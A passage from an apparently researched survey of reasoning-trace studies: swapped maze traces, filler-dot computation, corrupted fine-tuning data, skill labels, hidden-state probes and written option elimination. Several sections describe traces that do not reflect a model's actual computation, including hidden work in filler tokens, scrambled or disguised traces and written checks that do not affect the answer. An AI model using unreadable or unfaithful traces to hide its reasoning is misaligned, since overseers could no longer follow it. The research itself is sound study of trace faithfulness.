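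| Mazes used in training | Traces used in training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

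The last five columns give the percentage of correct routes on each type of test maze. Only the last two types can have loops. For the Wilson models, swapping the traces changed little except on the cave-like drunkard's-walk mazes. Among the random-wall models, the one trained on swapped traces did better on every type, and by more than 30 points on the two that can have loops. When the researchers repeated the random-wall training from different starting weights, the swapped model's lead on drunkard's-walk mazes narrowed to 21.5 points (87.8% against 66.3%).

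In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped and recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency across the training data matters more than the traces' meaning. Reinforcement learning on correct routes improved accuracy without making the traces more valid. The Wilson model trained on swapped traces rose from 83.3% to 99.5% on Wilson mazes, but still none of its traces were valid. The random-wall model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own type of maze, while the share of its correct routes with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

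An irrelevant trace might help for at least two reasons. It still contains general information about mazes, such as which cells are next to each other. It also gives the model thousands of extra tokens, and therefore more computation, before it answers. The maze experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Dots in place of steps

Earlier work had shown that extra tokens alone can be enough. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a 34-million-parameter model on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of short digit strings and must decide whether there are any three whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 work because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

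With lists of twelve strings, a model that answered immediately scored 66%, close to chance. A model that first wrote a row of dots scored 100%. The dots contain no information about the puzzle, but the model computes a hidden state at each one. Pfau and colleagues suggest that the model could add one pair of strings at each dot, check in the next layer whether a third string completes the sum, and then collect the results at the answer token. As evidence, they froze most of the trained model and varied how many dots its last attention layer could use. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

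Dots only help with problems that split into parts the model can solve at the same time. A written step can record a result for the next step to use, but a dot can't, because it is the same whatever the model has computed. Dots therefore add room for parallel work without allowing a longer chain of dependent operations. They were also hard to learn to use, and a model trained only on dots did no better than one that answered immediately. The successful models had also trained on written solutions that broke the puzzle into independent sums. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help.

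*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that large open models can benefit from filler such as dots without special training, although the prompts included five examples with filler. Pfau and colleagues had thought this unlikely for the language models of their time, citing tests by Lanham and colleagues, among others, that found no gain in commercial models. On a task called 2-fact addition, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting filler raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about letter positions, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which suggests that the models use the extra tokens to work on the question after reading it. These gains are much smaller than those on 3SUM, but they show that large models can do some useful work that the filler text doesn't describe.

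### The case against calling them thoughts

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) conclude that researchers should stop treating intermediate tokens as thoughts. They prefer neutral terms because words like "thinking" suggest that a trace shows users how the model reached its answer. Besides the maze results, they cite their group's experiment, which fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions. Models trained on incorrect intermediate steps did better than those trained on correct ones, though all the training examples had correct final answers.

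They also object to the importance DeepSeek gave to an "aha moment" in R1's traces. They argue that after a model writes "aha", its next pass differs only in having one more token to read, whereas a person who says "aha" may have just had a change of mind. So the word isn't proof of an insight, but the model could still have had one. It could have detected an error in the earlier text while computing the next token, and written "aha" as a result.

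The alternative they suggest, which they call speculative, is that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, a useful addition A is any text for which

P(model solves T, given T and A) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

A does not have to be true or readable to meet this condition. Strings of apparent gibberish can also change a model's behaviour, as in some attacks on safety training.

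In a study by the same group, people who saw a trace or a summary of one were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the solution itself instead of relying on the trace. They argue that even if a trace means what it appears to mean, this may be an accident of training on human text, so users can't count on it.

The recommendation to check solutions is sound whenever they can be checked. The broader claim depends on whether results from small models trained only on mazes also apply to large models trained on human text.

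### Pretrained models

Valmeekam and colleagues looked for the same effect in Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Routes only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
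| Correct traces and routes | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces and routes | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers consider these preliminary results largely consistent with the small-model findings because training on swapped traces greatly improved the model. But training on routes alone improved it just as much on Wilson mazes and more on drunkard's-walk mazes. Correct traces, however, raised accuracy on depth-first mazes by 21 points over routes alone. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen3-8B may already have been trained on similar mazes, but the experiment did not reproduce the main small-model finding that irrelevant traces are much better than none.

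Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested more kinds of damaged traces on a larger model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long traces that another model had written for difficult mathematics problems. They then repeated the training with traces damaged in different ways and averaged the scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

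| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Undamaged | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

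Li and colleagues conclude that models learn from the structure of a trace and that the content of individual steps matters little. Gandhi and colleagues likewise trained models on wrong solutions that showed useful habits such as backtracking. The small drops that Li and colleagues found are even less significant than they look, because AIME 2024, one of the four benchmarks, has only 30 questions, and three of them account for most of the gap between training on traces with right answers and training on traces with wrong ones.

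However, the tests of content were milder than they sound. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still consist mostly of correct steps. In PRM800K, most of the labelled steps were correct, although few of the solutions were. Randomising 70% of the digits also leaves the correct digit more likely than any other. If each replacement is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, the original digit appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the other 70%), and each of the other nine appears 7% of the time. A model trained on such data could therefore still learn which digit is correct. When all the digits are random, this difference disappears and accuracy collapses.

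The damage to structure also affected content. A step such as "so x must be 3" depends on an earlier step, and shuffling breaks that connection. The model trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its answers with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The replacement steps came from correct traces and each made sense by itself, but they were irrelevant to the problem. Training on them lowered the model's score to 12 points below where it was before training.

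This is strong evidence against extending the maze result to pretrained models in general. The comparison isn't exact, because a swapped maze trace is one continuous search through another maze, while these traces mixed steps from many problems. Fine-tuning can also harm a capable model for other reasons. Training the same model on ordinary short solutions lowered its score on the MATH500 benchmark from 84.8% to 70.4%.

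### Problems that need the steps

Model size and pretraining can't be the whole explanation, since training small models from scratch on irrelevant traces can also fail. Puduppully and colleagues, whose team includes Kambhampati, repeated the swap with their synthetic school maths problems. On problems of lengths seen in training, the model trained on swapped traces answered 82% correctly, while a model trained without traces answered 88%. The swapped model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. On problems longer than any in training, it did about as well as a program that always answers zero.

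They suggest the two tasks become harder in different ways. An unfamiliar type of maze has a new layout on a grid of the same size, whereas a longer maths problem needs more operations in sequence. This fits what is known about dots, which help with parallel work but can't store a result for the next step.

But a trace can store such results without being readable. In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the opening 30% of the sentences in each training trace and left the rest intact. The model learned to write a jumble followed by normal sentences, and none of its traces passed their checker. It still solved 75% of the fifteen-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model with no traces. The jumble contained the right names and numbers in the wrong order, so the model could still use them in later sentences. The disguised Catalan numbers that Levy and colleagues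 describe were also useful, though a reader couldn't take them at face value.

### Reinforcement learning after bad traces

Many reasoning models go through reinforcement learning after imitating traces, which can hide the effect of bad traces. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems from GSM8K in 361 setups. They inserted errors including wrong arithmetic, invented numbers and missing steps. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts gave the right answer.

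Before reinforcement learning, average accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every example was damaged. Two-thirds of the damaged setups had wrong final answers, with or without wrong steps, so faulty reasoning wasn't the only cause of the drop. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers then raised both averages to about 60%, and even the worst setup finished within two points of the clean one.

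A model trained on eight examples with absurd traces, one of which gives the sum of 655 and 115 as 26, reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning. Eight correct examples in the same format led to 60.9%, clean GSM8K traces to 60.7%, and reinforcement learning alone to 35.0%. It seems unlikely that wrong sums teach arithmetic better than right ones, so differences as small as those between the sets of examples may be partly chance. The large gap between any fine-tuning and none is more convincing. Misra and colleagues interpret it to mean that the examples teach the format of a trace and reinforcement learning finds reasoning that works.

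### Training gains and the trained model

The small maze models improved greatly when trained on traces unrelated to the mazes they had to solve. A gain from training on traces therefore doesn't show that the traces are correct, or that the trained model follows the steps it writes.

The success of a model trained on irrelevant traces also doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. When every trace is irrelevant, a model has to learn to solve the maze without relying on the trace's content. A model trained on correct traces could learn to use them, and finding out whether it did requires testing that model after training.

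*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports a test of whether the text of a trace matters to models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The researchers replaced a model's trace with one of similar length that it had written for a different question, then measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. If the trace served only as room for hidden computation, as filler dots do, the swap should have made no difference. The average probability fell for every model tested. This rules out the possibility that the text doesn't matter at all, but little else, because traces often state the answer near the end. A model that simply copied the answer from there would also have become less likely to give it after the swap.

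## Labelling the reasoning skills in a trace

A model can improve by training on wrong traces, perhaps because those traces still show useful habits, such as checking a result or giving up on a dead end. Researchers study these habits with skill labels, which don't indicate whether a step is correct.

### Four habits in a number game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

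The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to count how often four behaviours occurred in each trace. Verification means checking a result, and backtracking means dropping an approach that has failed. Subgoal setting means breaking a problem into smaller steps. Backward chaining means working back from the target. For example, a player who wants 32 and has a 4 looks for a way to make 8. The paper reports no human check of GPT-4o-mini's counts.

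The researchers gave two models with 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Qwen's accuracy began to rise sharply around the 30th of 250 training steps, as its traces grew longer and verification and backtracking became more common. Even before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviours that appear in successful attempts, so Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Llama showed them too rarely to improve as much.

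To test this, they first fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown traces, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces, with instructions to use only certain behaviours. After priming and the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Priming with empty traces, or with placeholder tokens of the same length as Claude's traces, left Llama at 30% to 35%. Llama did about as well when primed with only wrong solutions as with right ones.

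The wrong solutions here are wrong only in that they miss the target, and the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only right answers and correct format. The result therefore shows that these habits are a good starting point for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that correctness is unimportant. It also can't show that each habit helps by itself, because every priming set that contained any of the habits included backtracking. After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. Countdown suits trial and error, so other tasks may favour other habits.

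The placeholder tokens rule out length as the explanation, but Claude's traces differed from them in much more than the four behaviours. In a further experiment that came closer to isolating the behaviours, the researchers used another model to sort mathematical web pages by whether they showed the behaviours, and then to rewrite the pages as questions with worked reasoning. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on pages rich in the behaviours, but improved little after training on the same amount of text with few of them. Skill labels can therefore help a developer choose training data.

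These labels are less dependable as a measure of what a model is doing. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing checks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried combinations until one worked. It must still have compared its results with the target in some way, but a count of written checks would have fallen. Scores also depend on the counting rule. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses a longer list that includes the same four behaviours, but counts each at most once per response, whereas Gandhi and colleagues count every instance. If one model writes a single check in each of ten traces and another writes ten checks in one trace and none in the other nine, they tie under Gandhi and colleagues' rule, but the first scores ten times as high under *Critique-GRPO*'s.

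### Categories from Pólya, Schoenfeld and Bloom

Gandhi and colleagues chose their four behaviours partly because they are easy to spot. Researchers who want to label a whole trace need more categories, and several groups have taken them from older work on how people think and learn.

*How to Solve It* (George Pólya, 1945) divides mathematical problem solving into four stages: understanding the problem, planning, carrying out the plan and looking back. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) splits these stages into 28 operations and focuses on eight common ones: extraction (picking out given information), direct mapping (turning words into symbols), decomposition, recall, deduction, algebraic manipulation, arithmetic computation and final answer.

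In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) use the categories read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify and monitor, and add an eighth, answer. Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, developed the first seven from hundreds of hours of video of people thinking aloud as they solved problems.

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) applies a scheme that teachers use to set learning goals. The scheme's six levels are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating.

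By their definitions, the three schemes would label some typical steps as follows.

| Step | Pólya | Schoenfeld | Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating that two numbers add up to 10 | Extraction | Read | Remembering |
| Recalling that a circle's area is πr² | Recall | Analyse | Remembering |
| Rewriting x + y = 10 as y = 10 − x | Algebraic manipulation | Implement | Applying |
| Working out that 10 − 3 = 7 | Arithmetic computation | Implement | Applying |

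The choice of scheme can affect which models look unusual. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues call Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, a clear outlier because 28.4% of its steps were remembering, compared with 9% to 14% for the six other models they tested. In Li and colleagues' data, the same model looks ordinary. It spent 4.2% of its tokens on reading and 27.8% on analysing, close to DeepSeek-R1's 3.5% and 30.8%. The two papers used different problems, which may explain some of the difference. But a habit of recalling facts would also be easier to see under Bloom's scheme, because Schoenfeld's would count it as "analyse".

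### How well annotators agree

Li and colleagues' collection contains 410,991 sentences from 15 models, too many to label by hand. For collections this large, people usually label a sample, compare their labels with an LLM judge's, and use the judge to label the rest.

*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) sorts the steps of programming traces into eight actions, such as designing a solution, writing code and retrieving knowledge. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses only three labels: reflection, backtracking and other.

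| Source | Labels | Annotators compared | Sample | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | Three language models and a keyword list, in pairs | Not stated | Over 85% | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | 8 | GPT-5 and people | 7,067 sentences | 86.3% | 0.829 |
| Zoumpoulidi and colleagues | 6 | Llama-3.3-70B and each of two people | 1,633 steps | Not reported | 0.917 and 0.913 |
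| Yin and colleagues | 8 | Language models and two people | Random subset | Not reported | 0.816 |
| Jeong and colleagues | 8 | GPT-5 and the majority of three people | 84 spans | 76.2% | 0.715 |

Most of these figures are high, though they aren't fully comparable. In the Bloom and Pólya checks, people labelled passages that a model had already marked out, so the checks didn't test the boundaries between steps. People also found the Pólya labels hard to apply. All three annotators chose the same label for only 50 of the 84 spans. On three spans no two annotators agreed, and Jeong and colleagues counted those spans as misses for GPT-5.

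The 85% agreement reported by Zhang and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks, because it isn't corrected for chance. Suppose two annotators each label 80% of steps "other", 10% "reflection" and 10% "backtracking". They would agree on 66% of steps by chance (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), so 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of only 0.56.

One of the four annotators in that comparison was also a list of phrases. It labelled steps containing "wait" or "make sure" as reflection, and steps containing "alternatively" or "another way" as backtracking. Its labels matched each language model's on more than 85% of steps, which suggests that the models may have relied on much the same phrases. Such phrases can appear without any real reflection or backtracking, as they did in the answers of the model that Li, Cao and colleagues trained on shuffled steps.

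### Why agreement says little about computation

Every annotator in these checks saw only text, so a high kappa shows that the definitions are clear and readers can apply them consistently, but not what the model did. The model that has 17 × 6 = 102 stored could write, "Let me verify: 60 + 42 = 102". Every annotator would call this verification, even though the check played no part in the answer. Yin and colleagues accept this limit and treat their patterns as regularities in traces, not as direct evidence of hidden mechanisms.

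A model may have used a skill even if the labels don't show it. Li and colleagues could see only the final responses of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, and exploration made up less than 1% of them, compared with 9% to 14% for reasoning models with open traces. The OpenAI models may have explored just as much in the text that users can't see.

Zhang and colleagues studied a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and looked for directions in its hidden states that made it more certain of the next token. Shifting the hidden states along these directions as the model worked reduced the average number of reflection steps on the 2025 AIME from 90.5 to 33.8, and of backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question out of 30. A test this small could miss a moderate loss of accuracy, but the result suggests that the model did not need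 many of the steps that a judge would label as reflection.

### Labels and right answers

Skill labels would be more useful if they predicted something that annotators hadn't already read in the trace. Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 500 labelled traces to see which features were associated with correct answers. Traces with a larger share of exploration more often ended in wrong answers. Moving from exploration to monitoring, in which the language model comments on its own progress, was associated with correct answers, and moving straight from exploration to verification was associated with wrong ones.

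These are correlations, and the difficulty of the problems could explain some of them. A model probably explores more on a hard problem and is also more likely to get it wrong. The features included trace length but not problem difficulty, so we can't tell from the analysis whether exploring less would help.

Yin and colleagues had LLM judges label traces as coherent or incoherent, with people settling the uncertain cases. When a small DeepSeek model wrote programs, 56.4% of its incoherent traces went back and forth between retrieving knowledge and designing a solution, compared with 15.9% of its coherent ones. This comparison is partly circular because the judges' definition of coherence required steady progress towards a solution. A trace that kept returning to its design was therefore likely to be judged incoherent, whatever program it produced.

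Another of their tests avoids this problem. They trained a classifier to identify which of four programming tasks a trace came from, using only features of its sequence of labels. For the larger of their two main models, it was right about 86% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The task is known from the prompt and doesn't depend on a judgment about the trace, so the labels do capture real differences in what the traces contain.

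### Labelling the question instead of the model

Skill labels can also describe what a question requires, in which case it doesn't matter whether the trace is faithful. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024), Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues had GPT-4o write step-by-step solutions to about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks and name the skill used in each step. They then grouped the questions by skill and compared other models on each group.

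GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored within 0.4% of one another overall, but Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two on questions that involved computing molar mass and 19% less accurate on those that involved applying constitutional law. Newer models have replaced all three, so the method now matters more than the rankings.

To check the labels, the researchers had three language models judge whether each skill was relevant to its question. They mixed in an equal number of unrelated skills to catch a judge that approved everything. The judges accepted 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels, and people who checked a smaller sample accepted 95.7%. The rate was about the same for questions that GPT-4o got wrong. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o misread the notes in a piece of sheet music but correctly listed reading notes as a skill the question needed.

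The labels also helped predict which model would do best on a new question. For each model m, Moayeri and colleagues computed

score(m) = Σₛ (aₘₛ / nₛ) / Σₛ (1 / nₛ)

where s runs over the skills the question needs, aₘₛ is the model's accuracy on other questions that need skill s, and nₛ is the number of those questions. Dividing by nₛ gives more weight to specific skills. Suppose a question needs algebra, which 1,000 other questions share, and computing molar mass, which 100 share. Model A scores 80% on the algebra questions and 70% on the molar mass questions, and model B scores 84% and 50%. A's combined score is 0.71 and B's is 0.53, so the question goes to A even though B is better at algebra.

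Choosing a model in this way raised overall accuracy by about 3%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the method scored 62.9%, while the best single model scored 59.5%. But GPT-4o alone did better on five of the 12 benchmarks.

A model that scores low on questions labelled with a skill may still have that skill, because most questions need several. Moayeri and colleagues therefore turned single steps of GPT-4o's solutions into separate questions, asked each model the same thing five times, and counted how often it contradicted itself. Models contradicted themselves more on skills where they were less accurate (a correlation of −0.675), which supports the labels.

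The labels can't show how a model reached its answer. GPT-4o's solution is one way to solve a question, and another model might remember the answer or find it by ruling out the other options, which the paper's prompt lists as a skill. Moayeri and colleagues use the solutions to describe the data, and say they aren't analysing the model that wrote them.

### Looking for the labels inside the model

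Jeong and colleagues asked whether the operations that GPT-5 labels in a trace correspond to anything in the hidden states of the model that wrote it. They collected traces with correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B on two sets of mathematical and theorem-based problems. GPT-5 divided the traces into spans and labelled each span with one of the eight operations.

They then built a probe for each operation. For recall, they compressed the hidden states of the training spans into seven numbers chosen to separate the labels. They averaged these numbers over the recall spans (μ₁) and over all the other spans (μ₀), and used the difference as a direction:

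d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The denominator scales d to length 1. The recall score of a new span with compressed hidden state z is the dot product z · d. A higher score means the span looks more like the recall spans in the training data.

Jeong and colleagues measured the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen recall span scores higher than a randomly chosen span of another kind. Suppose three recall spans score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other spans score 0.6 and 0.2. The recall span scores higher in five of the six possible pairings with one of the other spans, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

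They compared the probes with two simpler classifiers. One classified a span only by its position in the trace, which is informative because extraction tends to come early and the final answer late. The other used only information about which words the span contained. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight operations.

| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
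| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Hidden states predicted the operation best in all three models, although the words alone also predicted it fairly well. The operations were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers, where even common words such as "so" and "the" had different hidden states depending on the operation around them. Qwen3-8B probes trained on the original problems also worked on two other benchmarks without retraining, with AUROCs of 0.938 and 0.948.

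Some kinds of label work less well. GPT-5 also labelled passages of the first Harry Potter novel with categories such as question, response and assertion, and the researchers trained probes on those labels in the same way. Averaged over layers, these probes scored 0.551, compared with 0.936 for the reasoning operations.

The probes could identify an operation even when the model had carried it out wrongly. In Qwen3-8B's traces with wrong final answers, the average AUROC was 0.955 for spans that contained a factual error and 0.971 for comparable spans that didn't. The hidden states for a step like 7 × 6 = 48 still look like arithmetic, so skill labels and correctness labels measure different things in the model as well as in the text.

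In the masking test, the researchers kept the text of a trace fixed but stopped the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it. The token's score for the span's operation fell. In a matched comparison with the novel, the average drop was 0.44 for the reasoning labels, while the novel's labels showed no overall drop. Masking a random earlier block generally had a smaller effect. The model therefore uses the text just before a span to represent the operation, which makes sense because a first word such as "so" gives little sign of what is coming. The test measured only the hidden state of that first token, so it doesn't show whether masking would change the model's answer.

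Together, these results are good evidence that the eight labels match something the model represents, which agreement between annotators could not show. The results don't extend to every skill label, because the eight don't include verification or backtracking, the two behaviours that mattered most in Countdown.

The comparison with words alone is also weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-5 chose the labels by reading the text, so a good enough reader could recover them from the text alone. The simpler classifier ignored word order and everything outside the span, so beating it shows that the hidden states contain more than vocabulary. It doesn't show that they contain information about the reasoning that is missing from the trace.

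The probes also can't show that an operation produced the answer. A model that reads a finished trace computes the same hidden states as it did when writing it, so a probe can't distinguish carrying out an operation from representing text that describes one. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the correspondence between text and hidden states is "faithful", but they mean that the two match, not that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. To test whether it does, they would have had to disrupt the representation of an operation and see whether the answer changed. They didn't try this, and they describe their analysis as mainly diagnostic.

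## Records of eliminated options in multiple-choice questions

A model's written elimination of an answer option is easier to test than most other reasoning steps because the model names the option and usually gives a reason for rejecting it. A researcher can change either the option or the reason and ask the question again.

### One question and two tests

In a made-up example, a model is asked: "Someone took a file from a locked office on Tuesday. Only a person who had a key and was in the building that day could have taken it. Ann has no key, Ben was abroad all day, and Dev was in hospital. Who took the file: (A) Ann, (B) Ben, (C) Carla or (D) Dev?" The model writes, "Ann has no key, Ben was abroad and Dev was in hospital, so it must be Carla", and answers C.

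An elimination record for this trace would list Ann (no key), Ben (abroad) and Dev (in hospital). All three entries are correct. Anyone who reads the record as evidence about the model also assumes that the model had stopped considering Ben, and had done so because he was abroad.

Suppose the model gives Carla a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.03. If it had ruled Ben out, deleting Ben from the list should leave the answer unchanged. The other probabilities would rise slightly, and Carla's would become 0.91 / 0.97, or about 0.94. This test is easy to pass, because removing an option with a probability of 0.03 makes little difference, whatever the reason for that low probability.

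It is harder to test whether the model eliminated Ben on the stated ground. If the researcher deletes "Ben was abroad all day" from the question, nothing rules Ben out, and Ben and Carla should each get about 0.47. If Ben stays at 0.03, the model had some other reason for passing over him. An even split is less conclusive, because a model that just picks whoever the question gives no details about would also split its answer between Ben and Carla. To separate the two explanations, the researcher can replace the sentence with "Ben was in the building all day." A model that uses the ground should then treat Ben as a serious candidate, while a model that uses the shortcut should still choose Carla.

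Deleting an option can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the trace. In *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) deleted every option whose letter had a below-average log-probability, then asked the question again. Compared with taking the highest-scoring letter without deleting any options, this raised the average accuracy of six models from 69.6% to 75.9% on arithmetic questions with seven options, and from 46.3% to 48.9% on MMLU-Pro. The highest-scoring option is never deleted, so the gain must come from questions on which a model changed its answer after low-scoring options were removed. The letters may be part of the cause, because models favour some letters over others and deleting option C turns the old D into the new C. Zhu and colleagues corrected the scores for this bias. Anyone who deletes an option to test a trace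 should also check what happens when the options are only reordered.

Many eliminations rest on general knowledge instead of a fact in the question. If a model rejects an option because spiders don't eat grass, that fact is stored in its weights, and a researcher can't remove it by editing the question. Most research on elimination has been less direct than either of these tests.

### Early results

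In 2023, language models were much better at recognising why a right answer was right than why a wrong one was wrong. Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, took 1,200 questions from ReClor, a set of reading questions from graduate admission exams. For each option, a crowdworker wrote one sentence explaining why it was right or wrong. A different worker then tried to match each sentence to its option. The researchers dropped the fifth that failed this check.

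They turned the rest into new multiple-choice questions. Each asks why one option was right or wrong, with the workers' sentences as the answer choices. After people checked that these could be answered, 3,003 subquestions on 943 of the exam questions remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Why the right option is right | Why a wrong option is wrong |
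|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.5 | 93.0 | 78.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.3 | 90.0 | 49.4 |
| InstructGPT | 71.8 | 88.4 | 57.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 56.2 | 84.5 | 59.1 |

People found the eliminations harder too, but the models' scores fell much further. Flan-UL2 scored 59.1%, the best result from any model that hadn't seen examples of the subquestions.

A question about a wrong option usually contains a negative, which could have made it harder to answer. To test this, Kawabata and Sugawara left out the subquestion and asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to match an option directly to its reason. It succeeded for 89.7% of the right options and 31.5% of the wrong ones. InstructGPT's accuracy on the exam questions was 72.2% without the workers' reasons. Adding the reasons for the right option raised it to 91.4%, but adding the reasons against the wrong options lowered it to 66.0%, although good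 reasons against some options should make the choice easier.

So a model could often choose the right option without recognising a person's grounds for rejecting the others. It may have rejected them on grounds of its own, or it may have picked the best option without rejecting anything. (Some of the human reasons were also poor. The researchers estimate about 10%.)

Ma and Du (2023), in *PoE*, had more success with elimination, and their method doesn't involve written reasons at all. A model first gives each option i a score sᵢ, and a program eliminates the option if

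sᵢ < (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose the scores in the missing-file question are −0.4 for Carla, −1.9 for Ben, −3.0 for Ann and −3.1 for Dev. The average is −2.1, so the program eliminates Ann and Dev. It replaces their names with a mask, tells the model to ignore them, and has the model score Ben and Carla again.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, this method beat the strongest one-step method on five of eight tasks. Ma and Du suspected that it suited logical problems best and tested it on eight more tasks. It scored 6.8 to 18.8 percentage points higher than the one-step method on the four logic tasks, but 2.3 to 6.2 points lower on the four that relied on common sense or social knowledge.

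Ma and Du call their method faithful, and in a narrow sense it is, because the eliminations are guaranteed to affect the answer. The program sets the score of every masked option to minus infinity, so the model can't choose one. Nobody can assume that eliminations in a written trace affect the answer. But the method's record contains only low scores, so it doesn't explain why the model scored an option low.

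*It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023) tested whether language models can identify the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. It cut questions from four commonsense and science datasets down to two options, so that identifying the wrong option also identified the right one. The paper tested GPT-3.5 and several sizes of Llama 2 and Falcon, with ten worked examples in each prompt. Every model did worse on every dataset when asked for the wrong option than when asked for the right one, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. The smaller models often did worse than guessing.

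The two ways of asking also led to different answers more often than chance variation would explain. On science questions from the ARC benchmark, GPT-3.5 with written reasoning gave the same answer 97.0% of the time when asked twice for the right option. When it was asked once for the right option and once for the wrong one, its answers were consistent only 85.5% of the time. Many errors in the traces that led to mistakes were ordinary faults of reasoning, but in many others the model argued for an option it was supposed to argue against.

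Balepur and colleagues also had Llama 2 eliminate options from full questions one at a time, and accuracy fell with each elimination. They asked the model to argue against an option, whereas Ma and Du's program eliminated options that the model had scored low as answers. The two results are compatible because a model can rank the options well and still write poor eliminations.

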